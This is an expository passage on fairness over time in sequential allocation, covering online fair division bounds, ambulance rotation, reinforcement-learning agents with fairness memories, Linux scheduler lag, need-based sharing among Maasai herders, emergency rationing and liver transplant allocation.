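Without knowledge of future items, an allocator cannot guarantee even PROP1. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, prove that it cannot guarantee any positive fraction of PROP1 against an opponent who sees each allocation before choosing the next item's values. The result still holds if recipients can add any fixed number of goods to their bundles, if the allocator knows how many items there will be, or if it uses a lottery.

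Benadè and colleagues proved the lower limit on worst-case envy mentioned earlier, which is about √T for T items and holds even with two recipients. Goldberg and colleagues give the exact statement, that envy is at least of order T^(r/2) for every constant r below 1. Random allocation nearly matches this limit, so careful record-keeping offers almost no advantage over a lottery in the worst case.

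Real donors do not choose their gifts to make recipients envious, so these results describe what an allocator can guarantee, not what usually happens. The allocator can guarantee much more if it knows in advance how much each recipient will value their favourite item. With that information, Neoh and Teh's method guarantees 19/30 of PROP1, about 63%, for any number of recipients, even if the allocator does not know when that item will arrive or what else is coming.

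An agent can also move items after allocating them. According to the survey *Online Fair Division* (2019), He and colleagues proved that an allocator without foresight must reallocate a number of items proportional to T to keep two recipients' bundles EF1. With three or more recipients, even an allocator with complete foresight must do so. Reallocation may be acceptable for laboratory equipment, but it is useless for meals or appointments.

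### What equal totals cost along the way

Elkind and colleagues prove that EF1 at every moment can conflict with Pareto optimality even for two recipients. For example, suppose A values four items at 4, 4, 3 and 3, in order of arrival, and B values them at 3, 3, 4 and 4. The best plan gives A the first two and B the last two, for 8 units each, and neither envies the other at the end. But this plan leaves B with nothing after two items, which violates EF1, so the recipients must split the first pair. They must then split the second pair as well, because giving both items to B would leave A too far behind. Both finish with 7 units, an eighth less than under the best plan.

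An allocator that looks only at the final totals can leave one recipient far behind for most of the sequence. Goldberg and colleagues describe a long run of small items followed by one large one. In one such sequence, 198 items worth 0.5 each to both recipients arrive before an item worth 100 to both. Giving every small item to A and the large one to B leaves a final gap of 1, but B has nothing for 198 steps. Alternating the small items keeps the gap at 0.5 or less until the last step, when it jumps to 100. Cumulative envy, the sum of the gaps after every step, is about 9,850 under the first plan and about 150 under the second.

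Whether the second plan is better depends on what the items are for. B might accept a long wait for a house, but not for food. Finding the plan with the lowest cumulative envy is also hard in general. Goldberg and colleagues (October 2026) prove that no fast method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the minimum, unless every NP-hard problem of this kind has a fast solution. The problem is easier if the allocator can choose the order of the items, as a food bank can with pallets in storage. For two recipients who agree on the items' values, a simple method then gets within 50% of the minimum.

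### Ambulances in Utrecht

Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, used real data to measure what is lost when totals are made more equal. The Dutch city of Utrecht had 19 ambulances, 18 bases and 217 zones. A zone counted as covered on a given day if the required number of ambulances, from one to four depending on population density, could reach it within 15 minutes. The researchers planned 30 days at a time and tried to minimise the difference in covered days between the best-served and worst-served zones.

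Each day's plan also had to cover a minimum share of the zones. Lowering that minimum left more freedom to rotate the ambulances.

| Minimum daily coverage | Days covered, best zone | Days covered, worst zone | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 22 | 95.4% |
| 90% | 30 | 23 | about 92% |
| 85% | 30 | 25 | 90.5% |

The worst-served zone gets three more days of cover a month in the last row than in the first, but the number of zones without adequate cover on an average day rises from about 10 to about 21. A health service might reasonably refuse that tradeoff, since people in the additional zones would get help more slowly on the day they need it.

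The results in the table also require at least 40 to 50% of the fleet to be free to change base from one day to the next. With a limit of 30% and the 95% minimum, the best schedule the researchers' program found in 20 minutes covered the worst zone on only 15 days. With a limit of 20% or less, it found no schedule in that time.

Lodi and colleagues also show when spreading fairness over time has no benefit. If the allocator can divide the resource freely and benefits are proportional to amounts, it can give each recipient their daily average for the month every day and reach the same totals. Rotation helps only with resources that can't be divided, such as ambulances.

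When items can't be divided, an agent may need a long time to make totals exactly equal. Suppose a charity gives out one parcel a day, worth 7, 11 or 13 units depending on which of three households receives it. Their totals can be equal only at a common multiple of the three numbers, the smallest of which is 1,001. The households need 143, 91 and 77 parcels to reach it, so the charity needs 311 days. If the parcels were worth 7, 7 and 14 units instead, five days would be enough.

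In one of Lodi and colleagues' examples, each of two recipients also benefits partly from what the other receives. Perfect equality takes 1,109 rounds, about three years if each round is a day, and the recipients have no guarantee of equality until then. After five rounds their totals differ by about 13%, but after 15 they can be within 0.1% of each other. A commitment that allows a small gap over a few weeks is therefore far more useful than one that promises perfect equality after several years.

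The same study shows that minimising inequality each day can leave everyone worse off over time. In its example, three districts share one ambulance. Stationing it in district 2 or 3 gives that district one unit of benefit, district 1 half a unit, and the remaining district nothing. Stationing it in district 1 gives that district a small benefit, say 0.1 units, and the others nothing. Alternating between districts 2 and 3 gives every district one unit after two days. But an allocator that minimises each day's gap sends the ambulance to district 1 both days, because a gap of 0.1 is smaller than a gap of 1. District 1 then has 0.2 units in total, and the others have nothing.

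### Telling alternation from long runs

Final totals do not show the order in which people were served, so detecting long runs requires looking at waiting times or short stretches of the sequence. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) takes perfect alternation as the ideal, meaning that each of n recipients is served exactly once in any n consecutive steps. One family of measures scores how close every window of n consecutive steps comes to this ideal. Another measure, Rotational Periodicity, combines how regular each recipient's waiting times are with how often they are served, and is much quicker to compute for large groups.

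For the charity's two households, the window covers two days, and there are 11 such windows in 12 days.

| Order of parcels | Final totals (A–B) | Windows in which both are served | Longest run without a parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B repeated | 6–6 | 11 | 1 day |
| A, B, B, A repeated | 6–6 | 6 | 2 days |
| Six days of A, then six of B | 6–6 | 1 | 6 days |

Order-sensitive measures can also rank the same patterns differently. The pattern A, B, B, A cancels out the households' leads exactly, which simple alternation does not, but it scores much lower on windows and makes people wait longer. The wait probably matters more for food, while the lead might matter more for a privilege such as first choice of shifts.

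Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the measures on a game in which two to ten simple learning programs compete for one jar of honey in every round. With three or more players, the programs' totals were nearly equal, scoring above 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure, but the programs took turns 7 to 35% less well than random players on one of the window measures. With two players, one program monopolised the honey, which was visible in the totals. The researchers deliberately chose a basic learning method, so the result provides little evidence about what better programs could do.

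## How much of the past should the agent count?

An allocator that looks only at the present cannot, in general, keep totals equal. If the charity's two households are equally needy every day, every morning looks the same. An allocator without a record must then use the same probabilities each time, and the totals move apart as they do under the daily coin toss. The allocator could use a calendar instead of a record, giving to A on odd days and B on even days, but that stops working once B misses a few days.

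### Adding a memory to the state

Alamdari and colleagues solve this by making the fairness memory part of the state. They specify what the memory can contain, its initial contents, and a rule for updating it after each action. The charity's memory could be two parcel counts, so that giving A a parcel turns (3, 2) into (4, 2). The allocator then chooses using both today's situation and the counts. Standard methods for Markov decision processes work again, because the next state depends only on the current one and the action.

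They also prove that a finite memory can track recipients' status only if the status has a finite number of possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can work out the current value by reading the history one step at a time. A finite memory can't track parcel counts over an unlimited run because they can grow forever.

A smaller record is often enough. The allocator can subtract the lowest total from everyone's, so that (103, 102) becomes (1, 0), or reset all the counts to zero whenever they are equal. Both records stay small as long as the allocator keeps the gaps small. But they lose information required to compute some welfare functions. For example, an extra parcel doubles the product of totals when it takes someone from 1 to 2, but raises it by only about 1% when it takes someone from 101 to 102, and the allocator can't tell these cases apart from the gaps alone.

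### Learning from imagined memories

A larger memory gives a learning agent more to learn, because it must find out what to do in every combination of situation and record. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, speeds this up by reusing each experience. It builds on Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects the estimates after every step. At each step, FairQCM does the following:

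1. Choose some alternative memories, such as records in which one customer has already had two more doughnuts.
2. Take an action and observe what happens.
3. For each alternative memory, calculate the new memory and the fairness score that the same action would have produced.
4. Update the value estimates using both the real experience and the imagined ones.

This works because, given the current situation, the record doesn't affect what happens next. The order of the first two steps matters because an agent that imagined alternatives only after winning a lottery, for example, would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the basic version of FairQCM converges to the best policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

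They tested a neural-network version in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The agent's reward rises with the product of the customers' totals. Over 1,000 training runs of 100 steps each, FairQCM scored higher than agents that stored full counts, gaps or resetting counts, and higher than a network that learned its own summary of the past. The full-count agent had the same memory as FairQCM, so a better record cannot explain the difference between those two. Some of that difference may come from extra computation, since FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 examples and the full-count agent on batches of 64.

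FairQCM also did best in a lending simulation with two groups of two applicants, whose initial chances of repayment were 50% and 90%. The bank had to keep the number of loans to each group similar while making a 10% profit. All the methods reached the profit target, but FairQCM kept the groups' totals closest over the 40 steps.

### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh propose a memory in which older allocations count for less. If u(t) is the benefit a recipient gets at step t, the remembered total is

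Z(t) = γZ(t−1) + u(t),

where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the allocator remembers only the current step, and at γ = 1 it has full recall. Expanding the formula gives

Z(t) = u(t) + γu(t−1) + γ²u(t−2) + …

If no single benefit exceeds u_max and γ is below 1, then Z(t) is at most u_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = u_max/(1−γ), regardless of the length of the run. Under full recall, the total can grow by u_max at every step.

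The half-life is the number of steps after which an allocation counts for half as much as it did at first. Solving γ^h = ½ gives h = ln(½)/ln(γ).

| γ | Half-life in steps | Highest possible memory (u_max = 1) | What remains of 10 units after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| 1 | none | no limit | 10 |

Storing averages instead of totals does not avoid the problem. The average stays within limits, but the allocator must also know how many steps have passed, and that number keeps growing. Later allocations also change the average less and less.

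Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with 10 recipients and two items per step. An item's value to most recipients varied randomly between 0 and 1, but two advantaged recipients always valued it between 0.8 and 1. The agents learned by trial and error from a reward that gave fairness 90% of the weight. Runs lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps. The researchers judged every agent by recipients' undiscounted totals.

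The agent with no memory gave nearly everything to the two advantaged recipients. Full recall worked well up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than having no memory. Agents with discounted memories could learn fair policies at every length, so over long runs they produced more equal lifetime totals than the agent with full recall. The best discount factor γ depended on the goal. A value of 0.9 was enough to maximise the product of the recipients' totals, but maximising the smallest total required 0.99.

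### Is full recall the problem, or the learning method?

The result is better evidence about the learning method than about full recall. Every agent trained for 1 million steps in total, which took about five minutes on a desktop computer. That allows 10,000 practice runs of 100 steps, but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh accept that full recall should succeed with enough training, but argue that the training needed is very long and increases with the horizon. Some of the weaker agents seemed to be catching up when training ended.

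A rule that serves whoever has least so far needs no training. Here, it would give the two items to the two recipients with the lowest totals. Even the less advantaged recipients gain half a unit per item on average, so anyone who fell behind would soon catch up. The totals should stay within a few units of each other even after 10,000 steps, when each recipient would have about 1,100. In the doughnut test, Alamdari and colleagues compared the learners with a similar hand-written rule, which was the optimal turn-taking solution.

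Kumar and Yeoh also prove, more generally, that a memory updated by a fixed linear formula stays bounded for every possible sequence of allocations only if everything in it eventually fades. Those sequences include ones in which the allocator never corrects an imbalance. But an allocator that always serves whoever has least can store the gaps without discounting them, because its own decisions keep the gaps small.

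The counting rule would produce about 1.1 units of benefit per step, compared with 1.8 for the agent that favoured the advantaged recipients. A trained agent might still do better than the counting rule by waiting until a recipient who is behind values an item highly. If so, discounting is a reasonable way to make training easier, and the allocator can keep the full totals for checking.

Some standards do take a lot of computation to apply to a complete record. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) train agents to treat similar job applicants or bank customers similarly, which means comparing each new person with everyone before them. Ten thousand people make about 50 million pairs. The researchers therefore compare only a window of the most recent decisions. A decision counts fully until it leaves the window, whereas discounting reduces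 its weight gradually.

### When someone joins late

γ also determines how the allocator treats newcomers. In the earlier example, suppose Alice receives one unit at each of the 10 steps before Bob joins. After he joins, both want the single unit available at each step, and the allocator gives it to whoever has the lower remembered total.

With full recall, the agent counts 10 units for Alice and 0 for Bob when Bob arrives, so it gives Bob the next 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it counts only 6.5 units for Alice at that point, and her discounted total keeps shrinking while Bob's grows.

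| Units Bob has received | Alice's remembered total | Bob's remembered total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Bob gets five units before Alice's next turn. At γ = 0.99 he would get 10, as with full recall. The difference is much larger if Alice has been alone for longer. After 1,000 steps alone, full recall would make her wait another 1,000. With discounting, her wait never exceeds one half-life, rounded up to a whole step, which is 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99.

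But discounting is an indirect solution. Bob's claim is weaker because he was absent, not because Alice's units are old. The charity could account for his absence directly by starting both totals at zero when he joins.

An absent person sometimes has a claim. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, study people who pool resources such as computing time, with each contributing a fixed share. Their method tracks lending and borrowing. Anyone who uses more than their share goes into debt, and anyone whose unused share was borrowed gets priority later. If Bob had owned half of the supply from the start and let Alice use it, he would have lent her five units. Half of each later unit would already be his and the other half would repay the loan, so he would get the next 10 units. If he had owned nothing before he joined, he would have no credit. A record of totals would show 10 for Alice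 and 0 for Bob in both cases.

Equalising totals can also take away what someone contributed. A person who has used exactly their own share every day may lose it to someone who previously needed nothing. Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 users over 500 rounds with demand data from a Google computing cluster. When the allocator equalised totals, about 36% of users got less than they would have had by keeping their own share, although even the worst-affected user typically lost only about 4%. Under the ledger, no user got less than they would have had by keeping their own share, but totals were less equal. Relative to contributions, the worst-off user had 26% as much as the typical user under the ledger, 42% when the allocator equalised totals, and 8% when it had no memory.

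A ledger also gives people a reason to misreport their needs. Zahedi and Freeman give an example in which a user who falsely claims to need nothing in the first round builds up credit and finishes with 4.5 units instead of 4. They prove that no method that ignores users' identities can follow a ledger of this kind, avoid all waste and remove every incentive to lie at the same time.

### What a sleeping program keeps

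The same question arises in Linux whenever a program pauses. The Linux scheduler divides processor time among running programs, called tasks. Corbet (2023) explains in *An EEVDF CPU scheduler for Linux* that the scheduler tracks each task's "lag", which is the time it should have received minus the time it actually received. If five equal tasks compete for one second, each should get 200 milliseconds, so a task that got 250 has a lag of −50 milliseconds. Only tasks with a lag of zero or more are eligible for the next turn, though a task with negative lag can still run if no other task is waiting for the processor.

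Tasks often sleep while they wait for something, such as a keystroke. If the scheduler erased their lag immediately, a task that had used too much time could sleep for a moment and return without its debt. If the scheduler kept the lag forever, the task might have to wait because of past overuse that no longer affected anyone. Zijlstra, who maintains the scheduler, rejects both options in a note to the patch *sched/fair* (2024). He also rejects letting the debt fade with clock time, because lag makes sense only when tasks compete. According to *EEVDF Scheduler*, in the Linux documentation, a sleeping task with a debt stays in the queue while its debt shrinks, so a task that sleeps long enough returns with no debt.

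The same reasoning applies to the charity. Suppose it multiplies past totals by 0.9 every day and closes for two weeks when A is 10 parcels ahead. A's remembered lead falls to 2.3, although B hasn't received anything in the meantime. Discounting once per parcel handed out, instead of once per day, would avoid this.

Arrivals and departures complicate the accounts further. Guittot (2026), in *sched*, reports that new tasks can increase a sleeping task's debt, and proposes a change to prevent it. Lags are meant to add up to zero across all tasks, so when a task leaves for good with a debt, the others are still owed time that it can no longer give up. Corbet (2024), in *Zero total lag*, notes that the original 1995 design divides the difference among the remaining tasks, but he was unsure whether Linux does this. A charity would need a similar rule for a household that moves away.

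### What forgetting does to old wrongs

An allocator that remembers only totals cannot distinguish someone who was absent from someone it wrongly refused. If the charity had turned Bob away by mistake during Alice's first 10 steps, the remembered totals at γ = 0.9 would be the same as before. He would get five units back and stay five behind permanently.

If Bob goes into hospital for 10 steps at a time, with long periods of normal sharing in between, each stay leaves him about five units further behind. After 10 stays, he is about 50 units behind, even though the remembered totals are nearly equal by the end of each period of normal sharing.

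Delays make this worse. Suppose the charity discovers that 10 parcels in its records never reached Bob. If it corrects the entries 100 steps later, his remembered total at γ = 0.9 changes by less than a thousandth of a unit, too little to earn him another parcel. At γ = 0.99 he would recover three or four of the parcels. An allocator that wanted to favour Alice could therefore do so by delaying an investigation.

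Kumar and Yeoh support discounting partly with psychological research showing that people become more willing to forgive as time passes. But forgiving is up to the person who was wronged, whereas here the allocator chooses γ and forgets on that person's behalf. The research also provides no basis for deciding how many steps of an allocation process it should take to forget a missed meal or a missed operation.

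A charity could discount ordinary differences over time and keep a separate, undiscounted list of confirmed errors. If it found that 10 of Bob's parcels had gone missing, it would record a debt of 10 parcels and reduce that debt only as it delivered replacements.

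## What changes when allocation follows need?

An allocator that follows need can often do without a fairness memory, because past help shows up in recipients' present condition. If the charity fed household B well last week, B is less hungry today, so nobody has to look up the delivery. But the charity now has to measure hunger, which is harder than counting parcels.

A recipient's need is the amount by which they fall below an adequate level. If recipient i has xᵢ and the adequate level is Tᵢ, their shortfall is

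sᵢ = max(0, Tᵢ − xᵢ).

A household that requires 10 kg of rice a week is 3 kg short if it has 7 kg and has no need if it has 12 kg. The adequate level can differ between people. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2024), in *More Satisfaction, Less Equality*, give the example of people with weak immune systems, who need more resources to recover from the same virus.

In everyday speech, "need" also covers things that a shortfall doesn't measure. Severity is the harm that follows if the shortfall isn't met, so a shortfall of 3 kg is more severe in a household with a baby. Capacity to benefit is the good that another unit would do, which is nothing if the household has no fuel to cook the rice. Preference is what the household wants, which may be more rice than it requires.

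### Ways to share a shortage

If the supply S covers every shortfall, the charity can simply meet them all. If it doesn't, the charity has to choose between rules such as these:

- Largest shortfall first: give each unit to whoever has the largest remaining shortfall. If the resource is finely divisible, this brings the largest shortfalls down to a common level L, at which the sum of max(0, sᵢ − L) over all recipients equals S.
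- Equal fractions of need: give recipient i the amount S × sᵢ/(s₁ + … + sₙ).
- Most recipients at the adequate level: maximise the number of recipients who get at least sᵢ, which means filling the smallest shortfalls first.

Suppose households A, B and C are short of 2, 4 and 6 kg of rice, and the charity has 6 kg.

| Rule | Rice given (A–B–C) | Shortfalls left (A–B–C) | Households with enough |
|---|---|---|---|
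| Equal shares | 2–2–2 | 0–2–4 | 1 |
| Largest shortfall first | 0–2–4 | 2–2–2 | 0 |
| Equal fractions of need | 1–2–3 | 1–2–3 | 0 |
| Most households with enough | 2–4–0 | 0–0–6 | 2 |

Every row leaves 6 kg of need unmet, so the rules differ only in who bears the shortage. The choice between them depends heavily on whether partial help is useful. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need 5 units to survive when only 40 units are available. Equal shares give everyone 4 units, and all ten die. Equal fractions and largest shortfall first have the same result, but filling as many needs as possible saves eight people.

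A household that gets slightly too little rice is still better off than one that gets none, so there is less reason to concentrate the supply. Concentrating it is worse when the decision repeats. If the same shortfalls return every day, the last rule feeds A and B every time and never gives C anything, because C always needs the most rice.

### Giving to need and keeping accounts

Maasai herders in East Africa use both need and past transfers to decide who gets livestock. In a relationship called *osotua*, a herder asks for animals only when in need, and the partner gives if able, without creating a debt. In *esile*, which means debt, the recipient must repay.

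*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems by simulating pairs of herders. Each herder began with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to support a household. Herds grew by an average of 3.4% a year, up to a limit of 600, but drought or disease could strike either herd. A herd that stayed below 64 for two years in a row dropped out. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) reconstructs the model with a 10% chance each year that a herd loses about 30% of its animals.

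Under both systems, a herder asked for help when their herd fell below 64 animals. With need-based giving, the partner gave as many of the missing animals as they could without their own herd falling below 64. With account-keeping, the partner also refused if the herder still owed animals from an earlier request or had taken too long to repay, and could limit the size of the loan.

Herds survived longest when partners gave according to need, less long when they kept accounts to balance what they gave each other, and least long when they made no transfers. In Lightner and colleagues' version, only about a quarter of herds lasted 50 years when partners usually refused to help. Need-based giving also left wealth more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.52 under account-keeping and 0.58 without transfers.

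The advantage depends on several conditions. Aktipis and colleagues found that neither system reliably beat having no transfers unless herders gave at least 80% of the time when the rules required it. They also expect accounts to work well when needs are predictable. If one person always needs help on Tuesdays and the other on Fridays, the two can easily trade favours.

In *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021) extended the comparison to networks of 30 to 100 households over 100 years, running each of 528 combinations of settings 10,000 times. In networks where short chains of acquaintances connect everyone, when the chance that a shock would hit every household at once was 20% or less, need-based giving had a survival advantage of at least 5% in half of the settings. When that chance was above 70%, the two systems did equally badly because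 nobody had animals to spare.

Even in favourable conditions, the advantage of need-based giving was modest. With 30 households and a 10% chance of shared shocks, a random run with need-based giving had about a 55% chance of doing better than a random run with debts, where 50% would mean no difference. Campennì and colleagues attribute the advantage to the partnerships lost under the debt rule, since a herder who cuts off a debtor also loses someone who might have helped in a later drought. That reason doesn't apply to a charity supplied by donors, though refusing a hungry household because of what it received last year can do the same immediate damage.

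The threshold also creates a risk. If a herder with 70 animals gives 6 to a partner with 58, both end up with exactly 64, and the next loss will put either of them in need. *Social optima of need-based transfers* (2019) finds that the best transfers both restore those who have just suffered a disaster and leave wealth securely distributed.

### Rationing before all the needs are known

The charity in the rice example could see every shortfall before it gave anything away, but in an emergency, needs often appear one after another. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz, 2021) describes how the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had to send medical supplies to some states early in the COVID-19 pandemic while keeping enough for others whose outbreaks came later.

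In their model, each recipient arrives once, states a need dᵢ, and gets an amount xᵢ that the allocator can't change later. The fill rate is xᵢ/dᵢ, the fraction of the need that the allocator meets. The allocator tries to make the lowest fill rate as high as possible, using this rule:

xᵢ = min(dᵢ, remaining supply × dᵢ/(dᵢ + expected later need)).

Suppose the charity has 60 kg of rice for three villages. The first needs 40 kg, and the charity expects the other two to need 80 kg between them, so it gives the first village 60 × 40/120 = 20 kg. The second turns out to need 60 kg, and the charity now expects the third to need 20 kg. It gives the second village 40 × 60/80 = 30 kg and keeps 10 kg for the third. If the third village needs 20 kg as expected, all three have a fill rate of 50%. If it needs 40 kg, its fill rate is 25%. If the charity had instead met each village's full need in turn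 until the rice ran out, the third would have received nothing.

Manshadi and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold even if one recipient's need is related to another's. They compare the results with the fill rate everyone could have if total need were certain to equal its expected value.

- The lowest fill rate in each run, averaged over runs, is always at least half of this benchmark.
- Each recipient's average fill rate is always at least three-quarters of it.

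If expected need equals supply, the benchmark is 100%, and these guarantees are 50% and 75%. If expected need is twice the supply, the benchmark is 50%. The first guarantee is then at least 25%, and the second equals the benchmark. No other rule can guarantee more on either measure for a given number of recipients and ratio of expected need to supply. But both figures are averages, so a village may still do much worse in a particular emergency.

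A simpler method is to promise everyone the same fill rate in advance and meet requests at that rate until supplies run out. Even with the best choice of target, this can guarantee only about 41% of the benchmark on the first measure, because the allocator can't adjust when early requests show that later needs will be large. But a fixed target can have the better guarantee if total need is fairly predictable. Manshadi and colleagues show this when the standard deviation of total need is less than about 30% of its average.

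Forecasts also matter for fairness between early and late arrivals. If the allocator never gives anyone a higher fill rate than the lowest one so far, it protects the remaining supply, but the last recipient always has the lowest fill rate or ties for it. Manshadi and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this by letting a later fill rate rise when needs turn out smaller than expected.

### Livers for the most urgent patients

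Transplant services follow need when they offer a donated liver to the sickest suitable patient. Every candidate needs one liver, so services rank candidates by the severity of their illness rather than the size of their shortfall. In the United States, the main measure of severity since 2002 has been the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses blood tests and other data to estimate the risk of death without a transplant.

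US surgeons performed 11,458 liver transplants in 2024, 7.5% more than in 2023, according to *Organ transplants exceeded 48,000 in 2024* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the system. Demand still exceeds supply. *OPTN/SRTR 2022 Annual Data Report* (2024) reports 10,548 adults on the waiting list at the end of 2022. OpenAnesthesia's *Graft Allocation and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation* reports 12.3 deaths before transplant per 100 patient-years, or about 12 deaths if 100 patients each waited a year.

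The patient with the highest score doesn't always get the next liver. OpenAnesthesia explains that blood group, organ size and transport also affect the decision. *Exploring Disease-Specific Waitlist Outcomes in Simultaneous Liver-Kidney Transplantation* describes how, in February 2020, the United States replaced fixed donation areas with circles based on distance from the donor hospital. Such changes aimed, among other things, to reduce deaths on the list and regional differences in how sick patients had to be to get a liver.

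Ranking patients by urgency can give a different order from ranking them by benefit, because a very sick patient may die soon after surgery while a healthier one might live for decades with the same organ. *A donor-recipient ranking model to optimize long-term survival post liver transplant* uses records from 60,649 patients to rank candidates by benefit, measured as expected long-term survival. A service that adopted such a ranking could save more years of life overall, but it would pass over some patients who were closer to death.

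### When following need equalises totals

Following need can produce equal totals, a fixed gap, or a gap that keeps growing. Suppose household i starts with a shortfall of bᵢ parcels, its shortfall grows by rᵢ parcels a day, and each parcel it receives reduces the shortfall by 1. If household i has received Gᵢ parcels after t days, its shortfall is bᵢ + rᵢt − Gᵢ. When the charity serves the largest shortfall first and has brought the two households level, to within a parcel,

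G_A − G_B ≈ (b_A − b_B) + (r_A − r_B)t.

If A and B start equally far behind and their shortfalls grow at the same rate, both terms are zero, and the charity ends up alternating between them. If B starts 10 parcels further behind but the rates are equal, B gets 10 more parcels than A while catching up, and the gap then stays at 10. After 100 parcels, A has received 45 and B 55. If they start equally far behind but A's shortfall grows by 0.6 parcels a day and B's by 0.4, A has received 60 parcels after 100 days and B 40, and the gap of 20 grows by another 20 every 100 days.

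A disability or a chronic illness might cause a permanent difference in rates. Temporary differences can cancel out. In the 12-day example from the start, following need gave A eight parcels and B four. If the households' circumstances were reversed over the next 12 days, each would have 12 parcels after 24 days. If chance decides which household is needier each day, independently of the past, the totals drift apart as they do under a daily coin toss.

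Unequal starting points create a further problem when recipients value items differently. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) adapts EF1 by adding each recipient's starting level to the value of their bundle and ruling out complaints about anyone who received nothing. An allocation that meets this test may not exist, even when the items are identical.

For example, suppose the charity has three parcels. A starts at 0 and gains 1 unit from each parcel, while B starts at 10 and gains 10 from each. The charity can't satisfy both. If B gets any parcel, A objects because B would have at least 10 even without that parcel, which is more than A could reach. If A gets all three, B objects because, by B's valuation, A has 30, or 20 without one parcel, and B has only 10.

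Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker test that some allocation always passes, and a simple procedure that finds one. At first, only the recipients with the lowest starting level pick items. Each of the others joins once everyone already picking has reached that recipient's starting level. But if one of the early pickers gains almost nothing from each item, those who started higher may wait until no items are left.

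### A gap that never closes

The same difficulty can arise even when everyone starts from the same point. Suppose A and B each need 2 kg of food a day and C needs 20 kg. These needs reset every morning, and the charity has 6 kg a day to give. If it serves the largest shortfall first, C gets all the food every day and is still 14 kg short. A and B never receive anything, although 4 kg a day would meet both their needs.

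This is a serious objection to always serving the largest shortfall, but not to every need-based rule. Meeting the same fraction of each need would give A and B 0.5 kg each and C 5 kg. Meeting as many needs as possible would give each household 2 kg, which leaves C 18 kg short instead of 14. The charity could also limit what any one recipient can take, or guarantee the others a minimum first.

Osotua has a limit of this kind, because givers never go below their own threshold. A partner who is always in need can take their surplus but not the animals they live on. Any such limit means the person with the greatest need gets less, so the charity would need a reason for the level it chooses.

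### Need scores that are wrong or false

A rule based on need is only as good as its measure of need. The MELD score has treated men and women differently. *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025) found that women on the US liver list had a lower transplant rate than men and were more likely to die before a transplant. In July 2023, the United States introduced MELD 3.0, which takes sex into account. Simulations had predicted fewer deaths, but Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues found in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (2026) that the new score had not improved survival for women on the list.

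A score may also miss an entire kind of need. Some patients get extra MELD points by exception, most commonly for liver cancer, according to *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*. These exceptions correct known gaps in the score but bring back some of the judgement it is supposed to replace.

Recipients may misreport their needs, and the allocation rule determines whether they gain by overstating or understating them. In the example with shortfalls of 2, 4 and 6 kg, suppose A claims to be short of 6 kg instead of 2. Under equal fractions, A's allocation rises from 1 kg to 2.25 kg, which is more than A needs. Under largest shortfall first, it rises from nothing to about 2.7 kg. If the charity tries to bring as many households as possible up to the adequate level, C can get 2 kg instead of nothing by claiming a shortfall of 2 kg instead of 6.

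Manshadi and colleagues assume that recipients can't misreport their needs, because officials can verify needs in a disaster and false claims can bring severe penalties. Visible needs are also harder to fake. *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* (2021) reports three experiments with a total of 204 participants. When others could not see what participants had, they were more likely to ask for help they didn't need and to refuse requests they could have met. Cattle are hard to hide, and among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya, Aktipis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the number of animals in a person's herd and the number they owned.

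Making needs visible also has drawbacks. Kittel and colleagues had groups of three divide a sum of money. One member could bargain with each of the other two, who could not communicate with each other, and a deal between any two members settled the division for all three. Each participant had a threshold, the amount they had to receive before they could earn money from a set of tasks. When everyone could see the thresholds, more participants reached them, especially those with high ones. But people with low thresholds tended to get less than when thresholds were private, because the pair who decided gave them only what they needed instead of something closer to an equal share. Outside the laboratory, people who have to prove that they are poor may also feel ashamed, and some will not ask for help.

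Trying too hard to prevent false claims can do more harm than the claims themselves. Lightner and colleagues simulated groups of 2 to 16 herders and found that requests from people who were not in need had little or no effect on survival, as long as people in need still asked. Refusals always reduced survival, and reduced it more in larger groups. The researchers also asked 218 Maasai in Tanzania how many of 20 cows they would give a partner. The average was 2.8 after a drought and 2.4 if the partner wanted to pay for a second marriage. Only one person refused to give anything.

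This supports leniency when givers have a surplus, as the simulated herders did whenever they gave. The support is weaker when an allocator has only one liver or 6 kg of rice, because a false claim then takes from someone in need. Audits can catch some false claims, but the charity still has to decide how many genuine claims it is willing to reject by mistake.

### Shortfalls that recipients could have avoided

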